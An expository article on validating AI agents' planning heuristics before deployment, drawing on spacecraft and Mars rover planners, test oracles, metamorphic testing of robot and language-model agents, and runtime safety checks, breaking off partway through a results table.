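# Validating the Planning Heuristics of AI Agents Before Deployment in Open Environments

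## What planning heuristics are and why they are hard to validate

A planner is software that chooses and orders actions to reach goals from a given state. A planning heuristic is a rule or estimate that guides those choices without guaranteeing that they are right. Even a short list of goals allows more combinations of actions and times than a computer can examine, so planners use heuristics to decide what to try first, what to schedule and when to stop searching. Validating those heuristics before deployment means gathering evidence that they will work in the system's operating environment, which may be impossible to reproduce in a laboratory.

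Spacecraft engineers have dealt with this problem since the 1990s, because a distant craft cannot wait for instructions. A satellite in low Earth orbit typically gets eight contacts with the ground a day, and some deep-space missions get one a week or fewer (Tran, Chien and colleagues, *Safe Agents in Space*, 2005). The alternative to planning on board is a fixed timetable written on Earth, which wastes time. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which command sequences finished more than 20 percent early on average, because operators had allowed for long durations. The rover then stayed awake, using energy, until the next fixed start time.

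Most of the evidence comes from three missions. The Remote Agent, which controlled NASA's Deep Space One probe for about 48 hours in 1999, was the first significant AI software in space, and the Autonomous Sciencecraft software later ran the Earth Observing One satellite until 2017 (Chien, *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, 2022). The Perseverance rover has used an onboard planner on Mars since October 2023. By 25 September 2025, that planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 Martian days (Chien, *Trusted AI on Mars*, 2025).

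### A rover with three activities

Suppose a rover starts up at 10:00 with 90 units of charge. An orbiter passes overhead at 14:00. By then, the rover must have finished three activities, one at a time, and have at least 5 units left.

| Activity | Duration | Energy | Must finish by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph a distant cliff | 1 hour | 10 | 12:00, when shadow covers the cliff |
| Measure the soil | 1 hour | 20 | 14:00 |
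| Drive | 2 hours | 60 if it starts at 10:00, 55 at 11:00, 45 at 12:00 | 14:00 |

The drive takes less energy later in the morning because cold motors need more heating before they can turn, an effect that Perseverance's planner also has to handle. Three of the six possible orders fail because the photograph comes too late. Of the other three, photograph then soil then drive and soil then photograph then drive each use 75 units. Photograph then drive then soil uses 85 and leaves exactly the 5 units that the rule requires.

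*Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) lists the parts of a typical planning system as a domain model, a planning problem, a planner, a plan, an executive and a monitor. The domain model is the planner's description of possible actions, their effects and the constraints on them. Here it consists of the table and the rule about one activity at a time. The planning problem is the starting charge, the starting time and the three goals. The scheduler is the part of the planner that assigns times and resources, and the plan is the resulting timetable. The executive is the software that carries out the plan and reacts when execution departs from it, for instance by delaying the drive until the motors are warm. The monitor tracks charge and progress.

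*Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes a planner on the Earth Observing One spacecraft that responded to events over tens of minutes and an executive that responded within seconds. A single activity in the plan usually took tens or hundreds of spacecraft commands to carry out.

### Three forms of heuristic

In a search, the heuristic is often an explicit estimate of the resources a plan will use. The planner builds partial plans and gives each a score, f = g + h, where g is the energy that the activities placed so far will use and h is an estimate of what the rest will need. It always extends the partial plan with the lowest score. Suppose the search has placed the photograph first. If the drive comes next, g is 65 and the soil measurement will add 20, for a score of 85. If the soil measurement comes next, g is 30 and the drive will add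 45, for a score of 75. With an accurate h, the search takes the soil-first branch. But if h assumes the 10:00 rate of 60 for every drive not yet placed, that branch scores 90, so the search extends the drive-first branch and stops with the 85-unit plan. The only loss is 10 units of energy, since the plan still satisfies every constraint in the table.

The opposite mistake, estimating the drive's cost as zero, still lets the search find the lowest-cost plan but makes it examine more partial plans first. (An estimate that never exceeds the true lowest cost is called admissible, and this kind of search always returns the lowest-cost plan when its estimates are admissible.) So if the domain model is correct and the search is complete, meaning it finds a plan whenever one exists, a wrong estimate makes the search slower or the plan worse.

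Flight software can seldom rely on that result in full. Jónsson, Morris and colleagues (2000), in *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, proved that the Remote Agent's basic planning procedure was complete. But this procedure alone could not generate the plans that the flight needed on a 25 MHz processor, so the engineers wrote search-control rules. Under one rule, when a camera had to be ready, the planner first tried adding a turning-on step in the earliest gap, then tried linking to a turning-on step already in the plan, and as a last resort pushed the requirement outside the planning period. With such rules, the planner explored 649 search nodes for a plan of 154 timed elements, and a perfect search would have needed 64 percent as many. Some rules, however, discarded alternatives outright, for example by trying only the earliest slot for an activity and giving up if it was taken, so the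 engineers could no longer guarantee completeness.

Perseverance's scheduler follows a fixed rule. It takes activities in order of priority, places each one at a time that satisfies all its constraints, and never moves or deletes it afterwards. Suppose the small rover used this scheduler and gave the drive the highest priority. The drive would take 10:00 to 12:00, leaving no valid time for the photograph, and the soil measurement would follow at noon. The rover would end its day with a free hour and no photograph, although three of the six possible orders would have fit all three activities. Chi, Chien and Agrawal (2018), in *Using Squeaky Wheel Optimization to Derive Problem Specific Control Information*, acknowledge that for some inputs Perseverance's scheduler fails to place every mandatory activity when a complete scheduler would. The designers accepted this because a search that never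 backtracks leaves more of the rover's slow processor free for other software.

The heuristic's results therefore depend mostly on the order of priorities. One rule that Chi and colleagues tested gives first place to the activity with the earliest "latest start time". On the small rover, that order is photograph (11:00), drive (12:00), soil (13:00), and all three fit. If the morning is slightly colder and the drive needs one more unit at any hour, the same rule places the photograph and the drive but drops the soil measurement, because it would leave only 4 units. All three would still have fitted in the order photograph, soil, drive, with 14 units to spare. A priority rule that works on the day of the test can therefore fail the next day. Expert judgment is not a safe substitute either. In experiments by Chi and colleagues, priorities found by repeatedly simulating the day's execution did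 better than priorities taken from a human expert's schedule.

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Its planning heuristic is a set of learned habits that nobody writes down as a formula or a sorted list. These habits show in how the agent splits a task and when it retries, stops or asks for help. For example, such an agent might control the rover through tools that start the heaters, the camera and the wheels. It takes the photograph, measures the soil and starts the drive at noon, but halfway along the wheels slip and the drive ends short of its target, with 15 units left in the battery. An agent that tends to retry orders the drive again and drains the battery, while one that tends to stop keeps the 15 units but misses the target. One that tends to ask for help may wait a long time for an answer. If the agent had split the drive into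 short legs and checked the charge after each, it might have noticed the slipping while it had more energy left.

When an agent acts directly, its habits determine what happens in the world. A poor cost estimate can lead a planner to a bad plan, but a separate check can still reject that plan before anything moves. An agent that acts directly has no pause for such a check unless somebody builds one in. It also has no separate table of actions and effects for an engineer to inspect, because what the model has learned about how drives go and when to retry them is stored in the same network weights. Some systems fall between these two. In December 2025, the Perseverance rover made two drives to demonstrate route planning with generative AI, and NASA (2026) published the planned and actual routes of the second drive side by side. The AI's output was a route, which people can examine before the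 rover moves.

### How planners fail and where the error lies

Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, divide planner failures into two types. A planner can fail to produce a plan within the time allowed, or it can produce an incorrect plan, which commands the spacecraft in a way that violates accepted requirements. They argue that plans will be correct if the domain model entails the requirements and the planner enforces the model. Someone must also check that the requirements themselves are complete and correct.

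As long as the planner enforces a sound model, a bad search heuristic can delay, worsen or prevent a plan, but it cannot make the plan unsafe. This is the main reason engineers have been willing to fly heuristics they could not fully test. This protection is weaker in a greedy scheduler, where dropping an activity may itself break a requirement. A language-model agent lacks it entirely unless other software enforces a model.

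An error can enter at four places, one of which is the heuristic. The heuristic is at fault when the model is right and a good plan exists, but the planner fails to find it. The Remote Agent's team ran into this problem when they shortened the planned experiment from six days to two. The shorter schedule had no slack between activities, and the search had to backtrack more. Smith and colleagues report new cases in which the planner ran out of time.

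The domain model may be wrong instead. If soft sand raises the energy needed for the noon drive from 45 units to 65, the best plan in the table needs 95 units, but the battery holds only 90, and improving the search will not help. Tran and colleagues found modelling errors to be the most common kind of anomaly on Earth Observing One. In July 2004, for example, the satellite did not begin a scheduled downlink because its executive's model required correct voltage and current readings from the transceiver before switching it on, but those readings were valid only after it was on.

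A requirement can be wrong even if everything built on it is correct. Suppose the small rover's heaters need 12 units to keep it alive overnight, but the rule mistakenly requires only 5. The order photograph, drive, soil then passes every check, but the rover freezes.

Finally, a sound plan can fail in execution. On 18 May 1999 the Remote Agent stopped commanding its spacecraft, which was otherwise healthy. Jónsson and colleagues trace the fault to a deadlock in the executive, in which parts of the program waited on one another; the planner had worked correctly.

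It is not always clear whether a fault lies in a planner's model or its heuristic. In January 2005, Earth Observing One skipped a scheduled ground contact. Some hours earlier, operators had manually switched on the transceiver for an unplanned contact. The scheduled contact began by switching the transceiver on, which the planner's model allowed only if it was off. The planner resolved this conflict immediately by deleting the contact. The conflict disappeared when the operators switched the transceiver off again, but the contact stayed deleted because restoring it so close to its start time was risky. The team removed the constraint from the model, but they could equally have blamed the heuristic. Tran and colleagues suggest as much when they note that a planner that waited to resolve conflicts until it had to would have kept the contact. Such heuristics existed for this planner only as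 experiments.

The Remote Agent's designers deliberately blurred the same distinction. They had wanted to keep the model, which describes what is possible, separate from the search control, which narrows it to what is desirable. But logically correct models were too slow to search, so they wrote control information into the model. Jónsson and colleagues say that this made the modelling fragile. Anyone who tests such a system is testing the heuristic and the model together, and a change to either can invalidate the evidence for both.

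Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation is checking that it does what its users need in the conditions of use. The small rover that freezes passes verification, because its plan left the 5 units that the specification asked for, but it fails validation. A heuristic complicates verification too, because nobody can specify that it will always be right. The specification has to set requirements for its results instead, such as how often a plan must arrive in time and how much worse it may be than the best possible plan.

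### Why testing cannot cover every case

Validating a heuristic by trying it on every situation it might meet is unattractive even for the small rover, because there are so many situations. If each of the three activities can end up to half an hour early or late, counted in whole minutes, there are 61 outcomes for each and 226,981 combinations for the three together. If the starting charge can also be any whole number from 50 to 90, the total passes nine million.

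The Remote Agent's planner had twenty input parameters. For testing, its engineers picked between two and ten values for each, which gives about 30 billion combinations, including impossible ones. Running them all at one test a second would take some 970 years. Even then, the tests would cover only a sample of the possible inputs, because several parameters could take any whole number and one had infinitely many settings.

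Replanning during execution multiplies the cases again. Perseverance's planner revises its schedule every hour while the rover is awake, and also when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. The 384 plans that Chien counted in the 2025 talk went through 10,688 scheduling cycles, or about 28 each. If each cycle had only two possible outcomes, a plan with 28 cycles could unfold in about 270 million ways. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) lists reducing this unbounded space to a finite number of tests among the main challenges of the test campaign.

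Similar inputs often produce similar plans, but not always, so testing a few representative cases is not enough. Heuristics introduce sharp edges, where a small change in input abruptly changes the plan. On the cold morning, for example, a difference of one unit of energy made the small rover lose its soil measurement. A tester who does not know where these edges are can sample on both sides of one without noticing it. Chien makes the general point that testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove that software is free of them.

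In an open environment, where the relevant conditions cannot all be listed or reproduced before use, the tester does not even know everything that might vary. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from recent missions. The asteroid Bennu proved so rocky that the OSIRIS-REx team judged its planned laser-based navigation too risky for touchdown and switched to an experimental method that used camera images. The InSight lander's heat probe never reached its target depth on Mars, probably because the ground was less cohesive than expected. Perseverance's first attempt to take a rock core failed when the rock crumbled to powder. Planning heuristics caused none of these problems, but the examples show that a list of test conditions can include only what somebody thought of, and a priority rule or retry habit tuned on that list will have the same gaps.

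Even a failed test can be hard to interpret. When a scheduler leaves out the photograph, the output doesn't show whether the priority rule excluded it or no schedule could have included it. Finding out may require a complete search, which the heuristic was meant to avoid. Smith and colleagues observe that deciding whether an arbitrary set of goals is impossible is at least as hard as planning. When the Remote Agent's planner produced no plan, their analysts checked the record of its search for excessive backtracking, or compared it with records of similar cases that had succeeded. A language-model agent's transcript of its steps helps, but analysts usually have no domain model from which to work out what the right step would have been.

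## Stating what a good plan is and checking it automatically

A program can check a plan only after someone has defined a good plan in terms the program can evaluate. Engineers turn each need, such as keeping a spacecraft working, into a condition on the plan's activities, times and resources. They then build a test oracle, a procedure that determines whether the outcome of a test was correct. If the conditions are wrong, the oracle will pass any bad plan that meets them.

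### From needs to requirements

For the small rover, the list of conditions might look like this:

| Need | Condition a program can check |
|---|---|
| The heaters must keep the rover alive overnight | At least 12 units of charge remain when the plan ends |
| The rover can do only one thing at a time | No two activities overlap |
| The memory holds 40 images | Images already stored plus images the plan will take come to 40 or fewer |
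| The rover needs its plan before the day starts | The planner returns a plan within five minutes |
| Scientists want all three activities | The plan contains the photograph, the soil measurement and the drive, each finished by its deadline |
| The planner suits ordinary mornings | The starting charge is between 50 and 90 units, and the ground is warmer than −80 °C |

When the minimum in the table is corrected from 5 units to 12, the order photograph, drive, soil fails because it leaves only 5. The order photograph, soil, drive leaves 15 and passes. The requirement to include all three activities is easy to forget, since engineers tend to think of safety first. Without it, an empty timetable would pass every check, because it uses no energy, has no overlaps and takes no time to produce.

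*Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, by Chien, Cichy and colleagues, describes how the Earth Observing One team collected its requirements in 2003, shortly before the planner was due to command the satellite. According to the operations document, Hyperion, one of the satellite's two imaging instruments, could stay on for at most 19 minutes before heat became a problem, and the other instrument for 60. The document also limited the data recorder to 63 files. Spreadsheets from the operations team gave timing rules, such as when a downlink should start relative to the moment the ground station picked up the satellite's signal. The modellers also read the list of conditions that triggered the satellite's automatic fault protection, reasoning that acceptable operations should never set it off.

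Documents like these record what operators already know to avoid, so the team added a safety review. Experts on each subsystem, including guidance, power, the data recorder and Hyperion, studied the commands the new software would issue and listed how they could endanger the satellite. For each hazard, the experts proposed safeguards at every level, from the operators' procedures to the flight software, and the team built all those that took reasonable effort.

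One hazard was leaving an instrument on until it overheated. The check for this finds the turn-off command that follows each turn-on command and measures the time between them. For Hyperion, an interval of 18 minutes passes and one of 20 minutes fails. Another hazard was sunlight entering an instrument. Operators could check the satellite's orientation whenever a cover was open, but the planner followed a simpler rule and scheduled turns only while the covers were closed. This rule is stricter than necessary, since many turns with an open cover would never point the instrument near the Sun, but a program can apply it without working out where the Sun is.

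Some modelling errors were still present in orbit, including the transceiver check that caused the satellite to lose a downlink in July 2004. A hazard review finds only the dangers its experts think of, and a safeguard can itself contain a mistake.

### Declaring the conditions of use

No list of requirements covers every situation, so engineers also declare a range of conditions in which people may use the planner. For example, the Remote Agent test plan described by Smith and colleagues required the planner to handle up to 20 imaging targets in an observing window and three to five images of each. Some limits applied to combinations of inputs. A plan for the 12-hour version of the experiment, for instance, would never include goals for the ion engine and would always start with the spacecraft in one of four idle states.

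A declared range can include quantities that nobody knows in advance, as long as somebody can bound them. The time Deep Space One needed to turn depended on its position, which the engineers would learn only in flight, so they tested a range of durations in which the longest was forty times the shortest. For Earth Observing One, staff identified an expected value for each of 38 parameters of the satellite's state and observation goals. The testers then set a range of acceptable values around each expected value and identified the extremes outside that range that were most likely to cause failure.

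The declared range also limits what testers can conclude from the results. The Remote Agent's testers concentrated on the goals that the mission expected to use, and reported that this gave them high confidence in inputs close to those goals and very low confidence in others. They suggest that a formal measure of how much of the input space or the model the tests cover could at least let a project manager know which inputs to avoid.

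The range also has to be enforced. Before the small rover calls its planner, a few lines of code can compare the charge and ground temperature with the declared limits, and fall back on a fixed timetable if either is outside them. This kind of check can't screen for soft sand if the rover discovers it only when the wheels slip. The designers would have to allow for soft sand with a margin, which would reduce the science the rover can do. If the rover had to reserve the 20 units that soft sand can add to a noon drive, no plan would fit all three activities.

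### The Remote Agent's two oracles

The Remote Agent's testers ran the planner on each test case and passed the result to two programs. One checked whether the planner had produced a plan in time, and the other checked whether the plan was correct.

The timing oracle passed a test if the planner produced a plan before the time limit. On the spacecraft, the executive requested each plan in advance and typically allowed between one and four hours. This check is simple, but deciding how often the planner had to pass it took more thought. There will always be some inputs for which a valid plan exists but the planner cannot find it in time, so Smith and colleagues wanted tests to show that the planner would finish in time for all of the most likely inputs and a high proportion of the rest.

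The correctness oracle loaded the plan into a database as facts about which activities and states the plan contained and when each began and ended. It then checked the plan against requirements written in first-order logic, a formal language that can express "for every" and "there exists". The constraints in the planner's domain model had a common form: if A is in the plan, then B must be too, and a temporal relation R must hold between them. In symbols, this is A → B ∧ R(A, B).

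Suppose the small rover's camera must be on throughout every photograph. Then A is a photograph, B is a period with the camera on, and R says that B contains A:

for every photograph A, there is a camera-on period B such that start(B) ≤ start(A) and end(A) ≤ end(B).

A plan that schedules the photograph from 11:00 to 12:00 and keeps the camera on from 10:55 to 12:00 satisfies both inequalities and passes. If the camera goes off at 11:40 instead, the second inequality fails, and the oracle can report which photograph and camera-on period broke the rule.

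The Remote Agent's testers automatically converted the domain model's constraints into statements of this kind and checked every plan against them. A violation would have meant that the planner's search was breaking the model's rules. But this check cannot find a mistake in the rules themselves, and Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself". If the rover's camera needs ten minutes to warm up but the model includes no warm-up time, the planner will switch the camera on at 11:00 for an 11:00 photograph. Every such plan will pass the check even though the photograph will be spoiled.

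A small discrepancy in the Earth Observing One paper shows how such a mistake could survive. The team's software generated many of the executive's checks from the planner's model. These checks were useful because they compared the model's assumptions with the satellite's actual state just before each activity. In the example Chien and colleagues print, for calibrating the Hyperion instrument, the paper's text and the code comments require the instrument's cover to be open, but the planner's model and the generated check require it to be closed. The error may be only in the comments. Even if the model is wrong, comparing it with the check would not reveal the problem, because the check was generated from the model, so someone who knows the instrument has to read the check.

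The Remote Agent's team dealt with this problem by writing a second specification, a small set of requirements in first-order logic, separate from the domain model. Spacecraft experts reviewed the requirements in English. A camera engineer reading the rover's requirements would notice that the warm-up was missing and add it as start(B) ≤ start(A) − 10 minutes. The plan with the camera on at 11:00 would then fail. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements might be incomplete and that the English the experts approved might not match the logic the oracle evaluated.

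The oracles could show that a requirement had failed but not why. In a typical round of testing, analysts spent two to three days on incorrect plans, where the oracle had at least identified the faulty parts, and eight to ten days on cases where the planner produced no plan.

Earth Observing One was already in operation, so the team could use its past records as another independent standard, which a new spacecraft would not have. The team could give the planner old science requests and compare its command sequences with the ones that operators had actually sent. If two commands were in a different order, the modellers might have missed a constraint. The team also compared the satellite's telemetry with its own software's predictions, and corrected the model over several rounds until the two agreed.

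### When nobody knows the right answer

These oracles cannot show whether a failure was avoidable. A car may, for instance, have a crash that no driver could have prevented. As with a missing plan, checking this directly requires a search that usually takes too much computation to run thousands of times.

Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing two runs of the same program. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.234 can still check that a program gives the same answer for 1.234 and for π − 1.234. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned policies, states the general rule that if inputs x and y stand in one relation, the outputs P(x) and P(y) must stand in another. A correct program must pass such a test, but an incorrect one can pass too, as a program that returns zero for every angle would in the sine example.

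*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) describes a relation suited to testing planning policies, which are functions that choose the next action from the current state. If a policy solves a task, it should also solve a strictly easier version. If it solves the original but fails the easier version, that failure was avoidable.

The same idea exposes the weakness in the small rover's scheduler, which places the activity with the earliest "latest start time" first. Suppose that on the cold morning a tester sets the soil measurement's deadline to 12:00. The photograph and the soil measurement must now both start by 11:00 and the drive by 12:00, so the scheduler places the drive last, and all three fit.

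The tester then moves the soil deadline from noon to 14:00 and changes nothing else. This makes the task easier, because any plan that finishes the soil measurement by noon also finishes it by 14:00. The result is the original cold-morning task, in which the scheduler puts the drive second and drops the soil measurement. The plan from the harder task also works here, which proves that the scheduler made a mistake without the tester having to search for the best schedule.

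Eniser and colleagues extend the argument to tasks with random events. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from state s, and P\*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If state t is easier than s, then P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s). If π nevertheless fails more often from t than from s, then

P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t).

So some other policy would fail less often from t than π does, and π has a bug there.

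They tried this on neural-network policies for three simple computer games. In one, a car drives through traffic on a two-lane highway, and removing another car makes the task easier. Their software collected varied game states by random play and compared each with up to 500 slightly easier or harder versions. It found thousands of distinct bugs, even in well-trained policies. The changes had to be small, since a policy that can handle heavy traffic will rarely crash on an empty road.

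Estimating failure probabilities takes many runs, so the software could also compare single runs with the same random events. A crash on the easier version then shows that a better course existed for those events, but it does not prove that the policy chose badly, because a decision that loses once may still be the best on average. In these games, most of the states that the quicker test flagged contained real bugs.

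Eniser and colleagues designed the easier versions by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) derives them automatically for classical planning problems, where a domain model describes every action. Its oracles found bugs much faster than oracles that search for a better plan, and a combination of the two types did best in almost every comparison.

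Symmetry is another relation testers can use. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from trained policies, such as "Pac-Man goes north when there is food to the north and no wall in the way". They extended these rules to related situations, such as other directions, and forced the policy to obey them. If the score rose, the policy had learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in its counterparts. The method exposed weaknesses in policies across eleven game and driving environments.

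### Robots and embodied agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied metamorphic testing to neural networks that control simulated robots. Checking only whether a robot reaches its goal can miss very inefficient routes. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated household robot that took 367 steps to find a toilet. When the testers added an intermediate goal, which should only have lengthened the trip, the robot took 113 steps.

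The tests covered four planning models and four kinds of change: a detour towards another object, one deliberately irrelevant action, a narrower camera view, and new lighting or furniture materials. None of these changes should make the best route shorter. Each combination of model and change had 200 original tests and 200 modified ones. On average, the modified run was shorter in 31.9 percent of cases.

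Each such case shows that a shorter route existed, but not that the robot made a poor decision with the information it had. The robots did not know where the objects they were searching for were, and Wu and colleagues attribute one of the shorter trips to the wider exploration that a detour had forced. Any reduction in steps also counted as a violation, so a robot whose routes varied purely at random would break the lighting rule about half the time. The violation rate therefore measures inconsistency as well as waste. The severe cases, in which the modified route was more than 20 percent shorter, are better evidence of poor planning.

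In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) compared metamorphic relations with an ordinary oracle that checks whether the robot reached its goal. They tested five models that turn images and an instruction in everyday language into arm movements, using two simulated robots and four tasks, such as picking up an object. They started with 1,864 tests that the robots had passed according to the goal check, and changed each one in five ways to produce 9,320 new tests. Replacing "pick" with "grab", dimming the light or adding an object away from the target should leave the arm's path much the same. Moving the target should shift the path by a similar amount, and changing the instruction to "don't pick the apple" should change the path substantially.

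A program measured the distance between the old and new paths and compared it with a tolerance. The number of failures that each method caught depended heavily on that tolerance:

| Tolerance | Goal check only | Relations only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 7,822 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 6,286 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 5,177 |

About 77 percent of the new tests violated the relations at the strictest tolerance, and 25 percent did at the loosest. These rates largely reflect how Valle and colleagues set the tolerances, at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so they give little evidence of how reliable the robots were. The kinds of failure each method found are more informative. In a sample of 192 failures that two experts examined, the goal check mostly found unfinished tasks, while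 the relations also exposed collisions, unsteady movements and needlessly long paths, many of them in runs that had reached the goal. A team that used only one of these oracles would miss a class of failures.

Relations can also test what an agent believes about its surroundings. In *MetaSpace*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked six models that can process images about scenes from household-robot, robot-arm and drone simulations, and checked whether their answers were consistent. If a model places a chair east of a table and the table east of a door, it must place the chair east of the door. Each model took 30,300 tests, and together they made 90,422 errors, about one for every two tests. Their average scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.52 on a scale where 1 means no violations, while five people who took a tenth of the tests averaged 0.96. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones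 have since replaced them. A good score on logical relations would not prove that a model sees correctly, because a model that always confused east with west would still pass the chair test.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the relation to language-model agents that use software tools, checking the final state of the system. If a request to book a meeting is worded in two ways, the agent should put the same meeting in the calendar each time, whatever steps it takes and however it phrases its reply. This suits agents that can reach a goal by many routes, but it would not catch an agent that books the same wrong meeting both times.

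### When the specification itself is wrong

Every oracle that checks plans against written requirements depends on how well someone has translated those requirements from ordinary language into formulas. Suppose an engineer writes that the camera must be on before photograph A, and somebody translates this as "there is a camera-on period B with start(B) < start(A)". The formula is well-formed and every good plan satisfies it, but so does a plan that turns the camera on at 10:40 and off at 10:50, then takes the photograph at 11:00, when the camera is off.

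Language models now do some of this translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents, and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. The reviewers report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. A checker that works from a wrong translation can approve an unsafe plan, a problem they call false assurance.

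Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which gave models an English description of a task and a formal list of the available actions. The models had to write the starting state and the goal in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. Of the files that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote without special training, 96.1 percent were readable by a program and 94.4 percent described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem. The 34.2 percent figure is for Google's Gemma 2 27B after further training on the task. The survey's range therefore reflects only two results, one from each model.

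The gap between 94.4 and 24.8 percent shows why it is not enough to check that a planner can find a plan for the translation. If the described goal is block A on B and B on C, a file with only A on B as its goal is easy to solve but wrong. Zuo and colleagues instead compared each file with a correct one. Their program turned both into graphs of objects and facts and added any facts that the goal implied but did not state. It then tested whether the objects in one graph could be matched with those in the other so that all the facts agreed. Two files that express the same task in different ways therefore count as equal.

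These percentages are weak evidence about how well today's models handle safety requirements. The models are from 2024, and the benchmark covers only three textbook domains, which involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Many errors arose because the models gave objects types, such as "block" or "room", in domains that did not use them. This is more a mistake in notation than a misunderstanding of the task, and accuracy rose considerably when the check ignored it. The models were also describing starting states and goals, not rules about what must never happen. Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues found that leading models produce well-formed temporal logic formulas more than 90 percent of the time, but that no study showed models getting the meaning wrong less than 10 percent of the time on open-ended tasks. They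 rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims.

The survey describes two ways to reduce these errors. In one, the software asks the user to clarify an ambiguous requirement, for example whether the camera must stay on until the photograph ends. In the other, it splits a complicated requirement into simpler parts and translates each separately. According to Dantas and colleagues, neither method eliminates errors in meaning. A clarifying question helps only if the software detects the ambiguity, and the engineer who wrote "before the photograph" may not have noticed it either.

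The spacecraft teams' methods also work on machine translations. An expert can read the formula back in plain English, as the Remote Agent's reviewers did. If it reads "the camera-on period starts before the photograph starts", the expert can more easily notice that it doesn't require the camera to stay on. Old plans that worked, like Earth Observing One's past command sequences, should all pass, and if one fails, the formula is probably too strict. To find out whether a formula is too loose, testers can break plans on purpose and check that they fail. If a tester changes a plan to switch the camera off ten minutes before the photograph and the plan still passes, the tester has found the mistranslation.

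A missing requirement is harder to find, because there is no formula to read back or to test with a broken plan. If the small rover's engineers don't know that parking on a slope can tip its antenna away from the orbiter, a plan can meet every condition in the table and still lose the day's data.

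## Limiting the damage a wrong heuristic can do

Engineers can greatly reduce what they have to validate by having a separate, simpler program check a heuristic's output before it takes effect. A bad suggestion then wastes time or leads to a worse plan, but it can't endanger the system unless the check fails too. Only the check needs the strictest evidence, but the heuristic still needs performance tests because a rover can stay safe without ever reaching its destination.

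### How Perseverance chooses a path

Perseverance's driving software, Enhanced Navigation (ENav), works this way. It is separate from the onboard planner that schedules the rover's day. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry et al., 2020) describes ENav's planning cycle.

ENav turns pairs of camera images into a height map of the ground. It then considers 1,694 paths. Each path starts with one of 14 turns on the spot (including no turn), followed by two three-metre arcs, each with one of 11 curvatures. A heuristic gives every path a penalty based on how long the manoeuvres take, how tilted and rough the ground is, and how far the end of the path is from the goal.

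ENav ranks the paths by score and tests the best one with Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), which checks whether the rover would be safe at points every 25 centimetres along the path. If any point is unsafe, ENav discards the path and tests the next. After finding a safe path, it keeps testing others until it reaches a set number of checks, normally 275, and then picks the best path that passed. The rover drives no more than the first metre of that path before it takes new images and repeats the process.

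*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes how ACE finds the lowest and highest ground each wheel might touch, then calculates the worst tilt, suspension angles and clearance those heights allow. This is simpler than a full simulation because ACE doesn't work out exactly how the rover will settle on the rocks.

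Suppose the small rover's belly sits 50 cm above the average height of its front and rear wheels, and must clear every rock by at least 20 cm. The ground is between 0 and 20 cm high where the front wheels might touch, and between 0 and 10 cm at the rear, so the belly could be 50 to 65 cm up. Over a rock 35 cm high, the clearance is between 15 and 30 cm, so the check rejects the position. The rover might have cleared the rock by 30 cm, but the check may wrongly reject safe positions as long as it never passes an unsafe one.

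Each ACE check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's processor. Testing all 1,694 paths would take more than 22,000 checks and over three minutes. If ENav has not found a path by the time the rover finishes its current movement, the rover must stop and wait. A poor ranking can therefore delay the rover, and in difficult terrain it can keep the rover from completing the drive.

### A learned model in the ranking

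Abcouwer and colleagues tried to improve the ranking with a neural network that predicts which positions ACE will reject. They ran ENav on 1,500 simulated terrains, took eight height maps from each run, and used ACE to label every point on each map for eight directions of travel. They trained the network on 9,500 of these maps, and its predictions on the other 2,500 were 95.3 percent accurate.

An error rate of almost one in twenty would be too high for the network to serve as a safety check. When the network is used to rank paths, a wrong prediction either wastes some checks on a path that ACE rejects or moves a good path down the list.

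The researchers then ran Monte Carlo trials, which repeat a simulation many times under varied conditions, on terrains that were not used to train the network. The rover had to reach a goal 80 metres away. A trial failed if the rover ran out of time, found no safe path or broke a safety limit. Terrain counted as benign if its slope was at most 15 degrees and rocks covered at most 7 percent of it, and as complex otherwise. Each experiment included 780 trials on complex terrain, and the researchers gave less weight in the averages to terrains that are rarer on Mars.

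A follow-up by Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022), in *MLNav*, added a set of paths with arcs of one, two and three metres. These are the results on complex terrain from both studies:

| Ranking and paths | Reached the goal | Extra distance over a straight line | ACE checks per cycle | Cycles with more than 275 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 69.9% | 25.4% | 377 | 20.0% |
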